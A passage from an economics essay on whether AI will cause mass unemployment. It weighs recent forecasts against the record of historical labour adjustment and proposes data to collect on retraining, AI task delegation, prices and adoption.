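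Other recent statements also differ. Goldman forecast in October that AI could displace one in 11 workers. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, signed a letter warning of possible "large-scale job displacement" (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. In the same month, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market so far (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). Despite that article's headline, McCrory's observation about the past does not refute a forecast for the next few years.

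### The case for trusting historical adjustment

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment. He does expect a great deal of disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for the people affected. He thinks individual roles may change quickly, but that the whole process will take years and probably decades. He also asks what the additional output would be for if AI produced both rapid growth and mass unemployment.

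Someone has to buy what AI produces, and people who grow richer may want more care, teaching or live music from other people. But if they mostly want things that machines make, output can grow without creating many jobs. Past spending shows only what people wanted when machines could provide much less.

History also includes more automation than a study of robots suggests. According to Atkinson, American productivity has risen about sevenfold since 1900. Under the break-even formula, that increase would have kept pay per worker constant even if machines had taken over 86% of the tasks people did in 1900 and people had found no new ones. People did find many new tasks, and unemployment is no higher than it was then. Anyone who predicts that large-scale automation must leave most people without work has to explain why it did not do so in the twentieth century.

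The best answer is that the shift away from farm work took more than a century and that machines could not do most of the new tasks. A farm worker's children had time to train as clerks, and no machine was learning clerical work as quickly as they were. If AI takes decades to spread, or remains poor at enough kinds of work, the historical record is a good guide and probably the best one available. It becomes less relevant if AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people invent them. Even then, a forecast of mass job losses would depend on the cost of machines, what people choose to buy from one another and how fast employers adopt the technology.

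### What data to collect

Levy Yeyati's model shows that retraining capacity matters a great deal, and it is probably the most important unmeasured number. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how quickly people retrain and find work after small and large layoffs in the same region. They would also need to know how fast colleges and employers can add training places.

Researchers also need records of what AI does without a person involved, because surveys of workers miss it. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through companies' own software involved handing over tasks, compared with about half of use on Claude's website. On the website, the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. These figures cover only one company's customers, and part of the increase came from a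 change in the model that classified the conversations.

Appel and her co-authors point out that the increase could have two causes with different consequences. If better models can do more tasks, the people who do those tasks are at greater risk. If users have learned to work with AI, those who adapt best may earn more. Usage records linked to payrolls could help separate the two. A jump in the week a new model appears would suggest that the model caused the increase, while a gradual rise between releases would suggest that users were learning.

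Researchers should study prices as closely as jobs. Where AI has already made a service much cheaper, they can measure whether sales are still rising or have levelled off, and use the results to replace the guesses for e in the calculation above. They should also track the wages of people who compete with AI, which may fall before employment does.

Feigenbaum and Gross could study telephone operators because records of when each city switched to dialling had survived. Governments could ask large employers to keep similar records of when each office starts using an AI system, and for which tasks. They could ask while some offices still have no AI system, because some of this information will be impossible to collect later.
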